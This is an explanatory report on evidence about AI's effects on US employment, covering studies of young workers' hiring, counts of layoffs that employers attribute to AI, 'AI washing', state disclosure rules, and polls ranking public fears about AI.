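AI explains the timing of the decline less well. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, February 2026) reported that the decline became significant only in 2024 after adjusting for shocks to each firm, and concluded that other factors had caused at least part of the earlier decline. The later start makes the AI explanation more believable for the later years, because few employers could have reorganised their hiring around a chatbot within weeks of its release. But the 19% figure is measured from November 2022, so it includes more than a year of decline for which AI was at most partly responsible.

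The end of the pandemic hiring boom is a more serious alternative explanation. In 2020, young people's employment held up much better in the most exposed occupations than in other jobs, but that advantage then disappeared. Their relative employment fell by about 30 percentage points from its peak in mid-2020. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that about 13 of those points only reversed the pandemic gain, while the other 17 took it below its 2018 and 2019 level. It had returned to that level by November 2022, and a simple return to normal should have stopped there. Removing technology firms or computer occupations from the data makes little difference, so a slump in the technology industry after the boom can't fully explain the decline.

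Some economists instead blame a job market in which employers neither hire nor fire much. Such a market hurts young people most because they are the ones who need to be hired. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later. In a general hiring freeze, the number of very young workers would therefore fall fastest in those jobs, with or without AI. The researchers reply that they see a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds. Their sample of that age group is small and its numbers fluctuate, so the reply weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out.

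### Remote work

In June 2026, economists at the New York Fed proposed that working from home was the main cause of the weak hiring. Managers find it hard to train people they rarely meet, so companies with scattered staff may prefer to hire people who already know the job. According to the New York Fed's *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), remote work can explain 64% of the recent increase in unemployment among young graduates.

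The economists compared occupations that people can do from home, such as software development, with those that require being there in person, such as nursing. Among young graduates in the first group, unemployment rose by about one percentage point between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, while it fell slightly for graduates aged 29 and over (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In the second group, they found little difference between young and old. The result held after they controlled for AI, according to Fox 29's *Blame this, not AI, for rising unemployment among young college graduates*.

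The study set out to explain a modest increase in unemployment among graduates under 29, which averaged 3.1% in the three years before the pandemic and 3.7% between 2022 and 2025, according to The Daily Upside. Remote work would account for about 0.4 of those 0.6 points, which leaves about 0.2 points, or two graduates in a thousand, for AI and everything else. But few employers relied on AI for much of 2022 to 2025, so the average for those years would understate any effect that began in 2024. In NPR's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026), one of the researchers said that the story could change over the next few years.

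Remote work appears to matter less in the Stanford data, where allowing for it reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15. Some jobs that mostly can't be done from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and bookkeeping clerk, are also fairly exposed to AI. Among jobs that can't be done from home, young people's employment still grew more slowly where exposure was higher, which remote work can't easily explain.

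By contrast, Lambert and Schindler, of the London School of Economics, found in online professional profiles and job advertisements that the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring fades once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied their method as closely as they could with ADP's records, and the link with AI grew stronger while the one with remote work largely disappeared. Because nearly the same method gave opposite results on the two sets of records, neither result deserves much confidence. Jobs that suit AI usually also suit working from home, and firms that went remote may have been quicker to adopt AI, so separating their effects will take better data than anyone has used so far.

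### Education

Controlling for education halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. This result most complicates the argument that AI caused the weak hiring. Occupations exposed to AI employ many graduates, while in the least exposed fifth, graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any occupation. The researchers therefore have few pairs of jobs that differ in exposure but not in schooling.

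School and university closures during the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. If so, employers would have become warier of them even without AI, and the smaller estimate, 9 points, is the better one. But AI may be best at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 points is closer to the truth. The researchers treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

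"Canaries in the Coal Mine?", the study people cite most often about AI and graduates, split occupations by the share of workers with degrees. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, but it differed relatively little between jobs more and less exposed to AI. The difference was clearest in occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees. This may be partly because almost all graduate jobs are at least somewhat exposed, which leaves little contrast to measure. Even so, the study's evidence about the effect of AI is more convincing for office clerks than for graduates.

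The number of graduates matters too. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, argued in a 2025 report that the supply of graduates was growing just as employers were automating junior tasks, according to eWeek's *AI Takes on Entry-Level Work, Leaving Millions of College Grads Without Jobs*. More applicants for the same number of jobs would raise graduate unemployment even without AI.

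### Does the payroll sample match the country?

ADP's sample has a larger share of big firms and highly exposed occupations than the American economy does. To see how much this matters, the researchers made the same comparison with the American Community Survey, a large government survey whose data ran to 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in ADP's records but only about 2 points in the survey, which was not distinguishable from zero given the margin of error.

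The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, where the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. They disagree on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the more exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference. The decline appears real in the private-sector office jobs where many graduates hope to start their careers, but applying the 19% figure to the whole country would overstate the decline several times over, at least in the data up to 2024.

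### Studies that find little effect

Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab, whose early results counted against the idea that jobs were already collapsing, have continued to find little effect from AI. Their October 2025 report, summarised in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI was widespread. A later update still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. The researchers compare the pattern with the spread of computers in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s.

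This conflicts less with the Stanford study than it seems to. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in ADP's sample, and a little over half of them started out in exposed jobs. A 19% shortfall in that exposed group amounts to about 1% of all employment, which a survey of the whole workforce could easily miss, particularly if some of the young people found other jobs.

The strongest evidence against an effect comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys of chatbot use to official records of everyone's pay and hours. In a 2025 study of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including accountants and software developers, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared changes in pay and hours between people and workplaces that adopted chatbots and those that did not. They found no significant effect in any of the occupations and could rule out an average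 effect of more than 1% (FlowingData, 2025).

The updated version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), reaches much the same conclusion with a wider margin, ruling out effects above 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. By then, most employers in exposed occupations had encouraged or organised the use of chatbots, and workers said they were more productive. Employers responded by rearranging tasks, and some chatbot users moved into better-paid occupations, though too few to affect average pay.

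Part of this evidence concerns people who already had jobs, so it can't show whether employers stopped hiring. But Humlum and Vestergaard also looked at total hours in each workplace, which should have fallen if employers had cut junior hiring sharply. The bigger limitation is that the study ends in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, when the adjusted decline in the Stanford data had only just begun. The Danish results are good evidence that AI had little effect on jobs in those two years, at least in Denmark, but much weaker evidence about 2025 and 2026.

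### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, estimated a much larger shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs in the United States, compared with what there would be if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that there are about 31.9 million such jobs, rather than the 33.4 million expected from the earlier trend. The researchers wrote that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" and that employers never hired them.

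White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. So just under half of the 1.5 million is a real decline, and the rest is jobs that would exist only if the old trend had continued. The total therefore depends on which trend is assumed. Earlier in 2026, the institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, estimated 3 million in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, using growth from 2015 to 2019. He also counted a larger group of industries, but much of the difference probably comes from the starting date. Those years were a steady expansion, while a trend that begins in 2005 includes the financial crisis.

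Levanon argues that neither the technology industry nor the pandemic can explain the gap. White-collar employment had returned to its old trend by late 2022 before falling below it again, and the information sector, which includes most technology companies, accounts for less than a tenth of the shortfall. Banks, insurers, consultancies and law firms account for more. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reported that output in these industries kept growing while employment fell by 1.9% from its peak in November 2022. This would be expected if AI were doing some of the work, but also if companies had hired too many people and then learned to manage without them.

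The peak came in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, which is early for AI to have stopped companies from hiring. The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers caution that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring may have contributed to the 1.5 million. That number also covers white-collar workers of every age, not just graduates. The researchers' figures for job advertisements are more relevant to people starting out. In the year to June 2026, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, and almost unchanged in the economy as a whole.

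## How many layoffs did AI cause?

Nobody knows how many Americans lost their jobs in 2025 because AI took over their work. The most quoted figure is the 54,836 job cuts that employers attributed to AI, 4.5% of the 1.2 million they announced that year. The true number could be lower, since some companies may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or higher, since others may not have disclosed AI's part in their decisions.

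### How the count works

The number comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026). Challenger is an outplacement firm, which employers pay to help the people they lay off find new work. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. It has had a category for AI since 2023. The cuts in that category are AI-attributed layoffs, meaning that the employer, or a firm that counts cuts, names AI as a reason. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that counts of these layoffs don't independently measure what drove each cut.

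The largest category in 2025 was the work of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's campaign to shrink the federal government.

| Stated reason | Cuts announced in 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| DOGE | 293,753 | 24.4% |
| Market and economic conditions | 253,206 | 21.0% |
| Closing of a store, unit or department | 191,480 | 15.9% |
| Restructuring | 133,611 | 11.1% |
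| Cost-cutting | 81,392 | 6.7% |
| Artificial intelligence | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| Technological update (possibly AI) | 20,219 | 1.7% |

The cuts listed under Challenger's 28 reasons add up exactly to the total, so each cut is counted under a single reason. But a layoff can have several causes. Suppose a software company hired too many people in 2021, then lost some customers, and now uses AI to write part of its code. If it lets 300 people go, all 300 are counted in one row of the table, depending on how the company words its announcement. AI may have played some part in the cuts under "restructuring", and only a small part in some of those under "artificial intelligence". Adding the whole "technological update" row to the AI row would raise AI's share to 6.2%.

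Employers blamed AI for layoffs equal to only about one job in 3,000, based on the roughly 163 million Americans who were employed in July 2025.

### Why the number jumps around

Employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). That is 2.6 times as many as in the same months of 2025. AI's share of all announced cuts grew even faster, from just under 5% to 21%, but about half of that increase came from a fall in the total. With the big federal cuts over, employers announced 692,510 cuts in total, 41% fewer than a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 12%.

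The monthly numbers are very uneven. Fortune (2025) put layoffs attributed to AI at just over 17,000 for the first nine months of 2025. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) put the total at 54,694 by the end of November, including 6,280 that month. That leaves about 31,000 for October, more than half of the 11-month total. The numbers were just as uneven in 2026. AI was the most common reason for layoffs in May, with 38,579 cuts (CME Group, 2026). After three quiet months in late summer and autumn, the November number was more than 16 times October's, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

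| Period | AI-attributed cuts | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | about 17,000 | 2% |
| October 2025 | about 31,000 | 20% |
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 9% |
| December 2025 | 142 | 0.4% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| August–October 2026 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |

Challenger's monthly count of layoffs attributed to AI depends mostly on when a few large employers announce cuts, not on changes in what AI can do. One announcement can change a whole year's figure. Amazon announced 14,000 cuts on 28 October 2025. Challenger's annual table doesn't show which companies' cuts are included under each reason, but if Challenger counted Amazon's under AI, they made up nearly half of October's AI total and a quarter of the year's.

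Some announcements are partly forecasts. In November 2026, Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, said it would reduce the workforce that makes and ships its products by 20% to 30% by 2030, and CFi.CN reported that it would do so through automation. The company can't yet know how well the automation will work, and it may cut fewer jobs than it announced if the results are poor. But Challenger counts plans when employers announce them, and CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, warns that the count doesn't separate layoffs due soon from later ones.

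Still, more than one company contributed to the November increase. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons, their highest monthly total on record. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, told Giella that the employers now blaming AI were "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies". Unlike technology firms, these companies don't sell AI, so they have less to gain from advertising what it can do.

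### The 14,000 jobs at Amazon

Amazon's cuts show how hard it is to identify the cause of even one large layoff. Andy Jassy's June memo predicted a smaller corporate workforce and mentioned more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications that were finished or in progress. In the October notice, Beth Galetti first cited bureaucracy and layers of management, then mentioned AI to explain why a company that was doing well would cut jobs. ABC News' headline, *Amazon to cut at least 14,000 jobs, blames advancement in AI* (2025), presented AI as the main reason.

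Two days later, Jassy rejected that reading on a call with investors, saying the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", as quoted in Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). He said they were about culture, and not really about money. When a company grows as fast as Amazon had, he said, it ends up with "a lot more people" and "a lot more layers", as quoted in CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs* (2025).

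Amazon cut about 16,000 more roles in January 2026. In a second message (Amazon, 2026), Galetti again gave organisational layers and bureaucracy as the reasons, and explained that some teams had not finished reorganising in October. This time Galetti did not cite AI as a reason.

Outsiders can check parts of this account. CRN reported quarterly sales of $180 billion, up 12% in a year, so Amazon was clearly not cutting jobs because it was short of money. Its workforce doubled during the pandemic, according to Fortune (2025), which fits Jassy's claim that the company grew too fast. But only 350,000 of Amazon's 1.56 million workers are corporate employees, so the doubling doesn't show that the offices were overstaffed. Neither of Galetti's messages lists the jobs that disappeared or describes who or what would do the work afterwards, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the cuts removed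 unnecessary managers or people whose work is now done by software.

Jassy also had a reason to play AI down. The cuts had set off talk of what Axios called a "job apocalypse", and Amazon needed its remaining staff to use the new tools without fearing that they were training their replacements. Still, "not right now" fits his June message, in which he expected AI to have its effect over several years. Most likely, Amazon was mainly undoing earlier hiring, and its managers were more willing to do so because they expected AI to let them manage with fewer people later. Challenger's table would have to list that decision under a single reason.

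### AI washing

Critics call it AI washing when a company blames AI for job cuts it made mainly for other reasons. Blaming AI lets the company avoid admitting that it hired too many people or is losing customers, and tell investors instead that it has become more efficient and will earn higher profits. A company that sells AI can also present its layoffs as evidence that its product works.

Blaming AI also offends nobody in power. A company that blames tariffs is criticising the president's policy, which some executives would surely rather avoid. Employers cited tariffs for only 7,908 cuts in 2025, although Challenger listed tariff uncertainty among the troubles of retailers, who announced 92,989 cuts. Tariffs may have caused few of those retail cuts.

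Employers could cite AI to hide many other causes of layoffs. Andy Challenger attributed the technology layoffs of 2025 to "over-hiring over the last decade" and the industry's rapid move into AI. Discussing the October figures in Fortune (2025), Challenger also mentioned rising costs and weaker spending by consumers and companies. All of these could apply to the same employer in the same month, so the employer could easily choose the most flattering explanation.

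There is less evidence that companies did this than that they had a motive to. Fortune (2026) treated research from Yale's Budget Lab as support for Amazon's position that AI had not displaced its workers. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data firm Lightcast, also disputed the idea that AI was replacing workers en masse, telling Human Resources Director that "we are not seeing that in the labor data".

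Those data are good evidence against mass replacement, but they are little help in detecting AI washing. Even if AI had caused all 54,836 cuts that employers attributed to it, they would amount to about 0.03% of American jobs, too few to notice in a national survey.

Looking at companies one at a time would be more useful. Human Resources Director suggests that a plan that doesn't specify the work AI will change "looks a lot like plain cost cutting". If an insurer says software now reads its claims and gives the number of claims, former employees and regulators can check whether that is true. If the insurer only mentions "an AI-driven future", or hires people abroad a few months later to read the claims, the charge of AI washing is much stronger. Nobody has checked all the announcements in Challenger's count this way, so the share of the total that is AI washing is unknown.

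### The New York checkbox

New York State tried asking employers directly. The WARN Act requires large employers to notify workers and the government before mass layoffs. In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's labour department to collect more information from these notices. Since March 2025, the form has asked whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and employers that answer yes must name the technology.

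National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies filed notices over the next year or so, and none ticked the box. They gave reasons such as the economy, a lost contract, bankruptcy, a sale of the business or a move.

That result is surprisingly low. Challenger listed 109,030 job cuts in New York in 2025. If employers there had blamed AI as often as employers nationwide, they would have attributed about 5,000 of those cuts to it. The comparison is rough because Challenger lists some cuts at a company's headquarters rather than where people worked, and a few large announcements account for much of the AI count. But the form asks only whether automation contributed, so even a partial role would count.

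In November 2025, a New York radio station reported Amazon's local cuts under the headline *Amazon Lays Off 660 NYC Workers Amid AI Shift* (710 WOR, 2025). A layoff of that size would normally require a notice, and no employer cited automation in a notice during that first year. The lack of such a notice is consistent with what Jassy told investors, but not with the headline.

National Law Review suggests that either AI was not contributing to mass layoffs in New York, or it was and employers did not report it. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Employers had several excuses for leaving the box on the form empty. The state had not changed the law itself, so they could not be sure they had to answer. They also had no clear definition of automation and did not know whether a minor contribution counted.

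Even an honest employer might struggle to say whether AI caused a layoff. In Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY*, an expert asked how anyone could attribute the loss of a single job to AI rather than to market conditions.

The empty boxes give some support to the charge of AI washing, since companies may be more careful on a government form than in a press release. But companies could also leave the boxes empty to hide real automation and avoid awkward questions from unions and politicians. A question that looks voluntary and doesn't define its terms doesn't produce a usable count.

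Other states have passed stricter laws. Starting in July 2027, California will require employers to say in mass layoff notices when AI is responsible, and the state will publish totals every quarter. A similar Connecticut law took effect in October 2026. If these laws include clear definitions, they could provide the first official numbers to compare with Challenger's.

### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

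Even an accurate count of layoffs would leave out the jobs that employers never fill, and the evidence on graduates points to weak hiring rather than dismissals.

A layoff count could leave out many jobs lost to AI through weak hiring. Employers have blamed AI for 214,218 job cuts since Challenger began tracking the reason in 2023. The Burning Glass Institute estimates that 1.5 million white-collar jobs are missing, seven times as many. If AI explained even one-seventh of that shortfall, it would have removed as many jobs through weak hiring as through all the layoffs attributed to it, though nobody has shown that it does.

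Small layoffs can also be missing from official records. Bloomberg Law notes that the federal law requiring layoff notices applies only to employers with at least 100 workers, and only when they lay off at least 50 at one site. A company that dismisses 20 people in each of five offices could avoid giving notice.

Counts of AI layoffs can also miss outsourced jobs. If a retailer replaces an outside call centre with a chatbot, the call centre's owner lays off the staff and may truthfully give the lost contract as the reason. Employers attributed 16,797 cuts to contract loss in 2025. AI could have indirectly caused some of these, although Andy Challenger attributed the service companies' losses to economic uncertainty, which often leads businesses to cut outside suppliers first.

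To fill part of this gap, both houses of New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would make many private employers report each year on how AI affects their hiring (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). The version that National Law Review described would also cover positions left unfilled. In late August, supporters were still asking Governor Hochul to sign the bill (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

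### From "cited" to "caused"

News reports often treated the reasons employers gave as established causes. Challenger's own wording made this easy. The firm wrote in its annual report that employers had "cited" AI for 142 cuts in December, and in the next sentence that AI had "been responsible for" 54,836 over the year. The trade magazine Communicate had already gone further with the headline *AI was directly behind 55,000 layoffs in 2025* (Communicate, 2025).

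Other reports were accurate but gave AI more prominence than its share of the cuts justified. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) contrasted 2025's 1.2 million job cuts with the promise that AI would create jobs, although it also explained that federal workers had suffered most. 710 WOR reported that employers had blamed AI and other technology for "a significant portion" of nearly one million cuts, but that portion was about 4% according to the figures available for the first nine months of the year.

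October 2025 was different because AI was the second most common reason employers gave for job cuts, behind one other category, possibly cost-cutting. Bloomberg Law's *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years* (2025) opened with AI reshaping industries, although Andy Challenger had mentioned the pandemic hiring boom first. Total layoffs and layoffs attributed to AI were both unusually high, and the figures came out a little over a week after Amazon's announcement. Employers blamed AI for about a fifth of the 153,074 cuts, but a reader could easily conclude that it was behind most of them.

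A report from the Office of Rep. Foushee (2025) described AI as a major factor in large-scale layoffs, using Challenger's October figures as evidence. It also cited an MIT finding that 95% of the corporate AI pilots studied never got beyond testing. Both statements can be true, since a company may cut jobs in the hope that AI will work, or to pay for it. But if most of the pilots failed, AI had probably not yet taken over the work of everyone whose job loss employers attributed to it.

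## Was job loss the AI harm people feared most?

Job loss was probably not the AI harm people feared most, although it was close to the top. In 2025, about seven in ten Americans told pollsters they were worried that AI would put too many people out of work, but slightly more were worried that it would cause political chaos. When people had to describe the main danger in their own words, only a small minority mentioned jobs. Job loss ranked differently across polls largely because pollsters asked different questions.

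### When pollsters list the harms

The best-known figure comes from a poll that Ipsos conducted for Reuters and described in *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). Ipsos surveyed 4,446 adults between 13 and 18 August 2025, using a panel that it recruits at random rather than from volunteers. The table combines figures from Ipsos, Lange and Alper's reporting for Reuters, and Quartz's *In the age of AI, most Americans fear for their jobs*.

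| Worry about AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Political chaos | 77% |
| Too many people permanently out of work | 71% |
| Consequences that people can't control | 67% |
| People giving up relationships for AI companions | about 67% |
| The electricity AI needs | 61% |
| A risk to the future of humankind | 58% |

People could express as many of these worries as they liked. The percentages add up to about 400, so the average person worried about four of the six harms. Since 77% worried about political chaos and 71% about jobs, at least 48% must have worried about both. But a closed-list question doesn't separate people who worry about their jobs every day from those who hadn't thought about the subject until Ipsos asked.

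Job loss came second, four points ahead of uncontrollable consequences. In a sample this large, chance is unlikely to produce a four-point gap, but a small change in wording could. The statement about jobs referred to AI "putting too many people out of work permanently", and "too many" already implies harm. A statement that AI would raise unemployment a little might have worried fewer people.

News reports gave jobs more prominence than the results did. Lange and Alper opened with job loss and mentioned the higher figure for political chaos further down. Quartz left out political chaos, and its headline said most Americans feared for "their jobs", although the statement was about workers in general. Far fewer people fear for their own jobs. In February 2026, 33% of working voters were concerned that AI would eliminate their job within five years, according to Echelon Insights' *February 2026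 Omnibus Topline* (2026).

Job loss also came second to another worry in the five-country survey in which people ranked AI below war and climate change. The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, ran the survey in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Its report, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), says 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about AI causing mass unemployment. However, Trippenbach and colleagues describe the same 57% as concerned about AI's effect on jobs and employment. That is a much milder worry, since a person can expect AI to make work less secure or less pleasant without expecting mass unemployment. The gap is only three points, so the exact wording matters, and neither description is enough to show which fear was greater.

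In other surveys, some fears ranked level with job loss or above it. In Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited*, a survey of 1,690 adults in June 2026, 72% agreed that AI would lead to fewer job opportunities, and the same share agreed that it threatened human connection. In April 2026, Fox News found that 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy, while 56% thought it hurt job creation. For *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. asked Americans to rate 16 concerns in October 2025, and misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Most of the other concerns were rated so similarly that their order means little.

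No other fear ranked above job loss in every one of these polls. Job loss usually ranked near the top, while the fears that rivaled it varied from poll to poll, partly because each pollster listed different ones. This is good evidence that the fear of job loss was widespread, but it doesn't show that it was the greatest fear.

### When people use their own words

An open-ended question lets people answer in their own words instead of choosing from a pollster's list. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults from 9 to 15 June 2025. Of these, 57% rated AI's risks for society as high or very high. The researchers asked about half of that group, 1,515 people, for their main reason, and then sorted the answers into categories. The table shows the most common categories from the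 full results (Pew Research Center, 2025).

| Main reason for rating AI's risks as high | Share of those asked |
|---|---|
| Weaker human abilities and connections | 27% |
| Less accurate information | 18% |
| Too little human control of AI | 17% |
| Misuse, such as scams and hacking | 11% |
| Job loss | 9% |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9% |
| No answer | 16% |

Of the people asked why they saw high risks from AI, only 9% mentioned job loss, even though the researchers counted some answers under more than one heading. If those people were typical of everyone who saw high risks, about 5% of American adults would have given job loss as a main reason. Two months later, 71% of respondents told Ipsos that job loss concerned them.

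Both numbers can be right. Suppose 100 people all worry about jobs, but 91 of them worry more about something else. All 100 would say yes if asked whether they worry about jobs, but only nine would name jobs as their main worry. Job loss could therefore be among the most widely shared fears about AI even if few people name it as their main one.

People also tend to name whatever comes to mind first. By June 2025, many Americans had seen a fake video or knew a student who used a chatbot to write essays, but few had met anyone who had lost a job to AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* quotes a teacher who feared that children would stop developing curiosity and critical thinking, a danger she could presumably see in her own classroom.

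The survey's design may have understated how much people worried about job loss. The researchers put the question only to people who considered AI's risks high, leaving out the 26% who called them medium. That group might well include people who expect AI to eliminate some jobs but also to cure diseases. The question was also about risks "for society", so some people may have set aside worries about their own pay.

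The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. In Pew's published list, the questions about risks come just after one about whether using AI will make people worse at doing things on their own. That question could have suggested this concern to respondents, and 22% of those who explained their high rating wrote that AI makes people dependent, lazy or less thoughtful. The question order doesn't explain why those who explained their rating mentioned false information twice as often as jobs.

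Grouping the answers also affects the ranking. Job loss is a single category, while the three largest categories each combine several kinds of answer. The 17% for human control includes 9% who wrote about AI taking over and 8% who wrote that nobody controls it. Some of the second group may have meant weak regulation. One man in his sixties wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI", which is a complaint about governments more than about machines that disobey. If only the answers about a takeover count as fear of losing control, that fear was exactly as common as fear of losing jobs. Even with every group split up, job loss stays well behind dependence on AI, and slightly behind misuse and the difficulty of telling what is real.

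In other open-ended polls, people mentioned jobs more readily in answer to some questions than to others. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which tracked more than 10,000 Americans between April and August, found that people who thought AI was unsafe mainly blamed inaccurate information, malicious use and a lack of control and regulation. Jobs were not among the main reasons, but people don't usually call something "unsafe" because it causes unemployment. In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, where people described their feelings about AI more freely, job loss was one of the three most common worries, along with weak regulation and misinformation.

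### Job loss used to come first

Americans were already worried about machines taking people's jobs years before 2025. In a 2017 Pew survey, three-quarters thought it at least somewhat realistic that robots and computers would eventually do most human jobs, and about as many worried about the consequences, according to Claims Journal (2017). Most still expected their own jobs to be safe.

Pew surveyed 10,260 adults in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, according to NPR's *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars* (2022). Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* reports that 37% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and that job loss was the most common reason they gave in response to an open-ended question, at 19% of answers. One woman in her seventies predicted that AI would eliminate jobs and wrote,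 "Then what will those people do to survive in life?" Privacy, surveillance and hacking came next at 16%, followed by the loss of human qualities at 12%. Only 8% mentioned AI becoming too powerful, and 7% mentioned people relying on it too much.

Between 2021 and 2025, job loss fell from 19% to 9%, and from first place to joint fifth among the categories in the table. This doesn't prove that the fear faded, because the 2021 question was about AI in daily life and went to people who were more concerned than excited, while the 2025 question was about risks to society and went to a larger group. As a share of all adults, job loss fell only from about 7% to about 5%.

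More likely, other fears grew faster. In 2021, few people had used a chatbot that could write an essay, so they had less reason to worry about students no longer writing their own. By 2025, many had seen people rely on one to think for them. Job loss was already the leading answer in 2021, when far fewer people were thinking about AI, which suggests that the public didn't first recognize this risk in 2025.

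People might have named jobs more often if they had been asked in December. Pew's interviews began 12 days after Dario Amodei's warning and ended two days before Andy Jassy's memo to Amazon's staff. Ipsos asked its questions in August, more than two months before Amazon's first large round of cuts. More young adults told Pew in 2026 than in 2024 that they expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but they could expect that without considering job loss the main danger.

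### When people must choose

*Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* was published in July 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank. It reports that voters "lean toward economic concerns" when choosing between two worries, AI disrupting the economy and AI escaping human control.

This is the most direct evidence that economic fears outweigh fears of losing control, but the foundation gives no percentages, sample size or interview dates for the question. "Lean" could mean 45% to 40%, or a much wider gap. The post is also from 2026, while the claim is about 2025. Economic disruption also covers more than job loss. A retired voter might choose it because she fears for her savings, and a shopkeeper because he expects his customers to have less money.

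A fear can also beat one alternative without being the greatest fear overall. The same post ranks job displacement as voters' second biggest worry about AI, just behind the models' trustworthiness and reliability. This matches the 2025 surveys that had respondents choose from a fixed list, in which job loss was near the top but rarely first.

Adding options to a poll can change which answer comes first. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll in which 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern as AI improves, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job loss. Combining the two electricity options, which together drew more than half the answers, would have widened electricity's lead, and splitting job loss into layoffs and weak hiring might have pushed both below 21%.

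Electricity was a much less common worry in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, ten points behind job loss. This may be because that poll asked about how much power AI needs, while the later one asked about electricity costs, which appear on everyone's bills. The questions differ so much that the two results can't show whether concern about electricity grew.

Whether Americans worry more about jobs or control also depends on the type of question. More people worry about jobs when they can choose both, and voters lean towards the economy when they must pick one. But in responses to Pew, concerns about control were almost twice as common as concerns about job loss, or equally common if only fears of a takeover are counted.

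### Searches and national priorities

Online searches may reveal more than poll answers because they are unprompted. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news stories linked the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, to conversations with an AI chatbot.

The timing suggests that neither extinction nor job loss drove public interest in regulation. Amodei's forecast in May and Jassy's memo in June received heavy coverage, but searches for "AI regulation" rose only after the stories about suicide. Still, these searches are a poor measure of fear. "AI extinction" is a campaigner's phrase, and a frightened person might type "will AI kill us" instead. Someone who fears for her job may search for vacancies or evening classes rather than AI. The low numbers suggest that few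 people were looking into extinction under that name, but they don't show what worried people more.

AI also ranks low among the problems Americans want solved. Each month, the polling firm Echelon Insights asks voters to pick the two biggest issues facing the country from a list. AI was not on the list in February 2026 but was by June, when 4% of 1,012 voters put it in their top two, according to Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026). Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) also put AI at 4%, compared with 45% for the cost of living and 22% for jobs and the economy.

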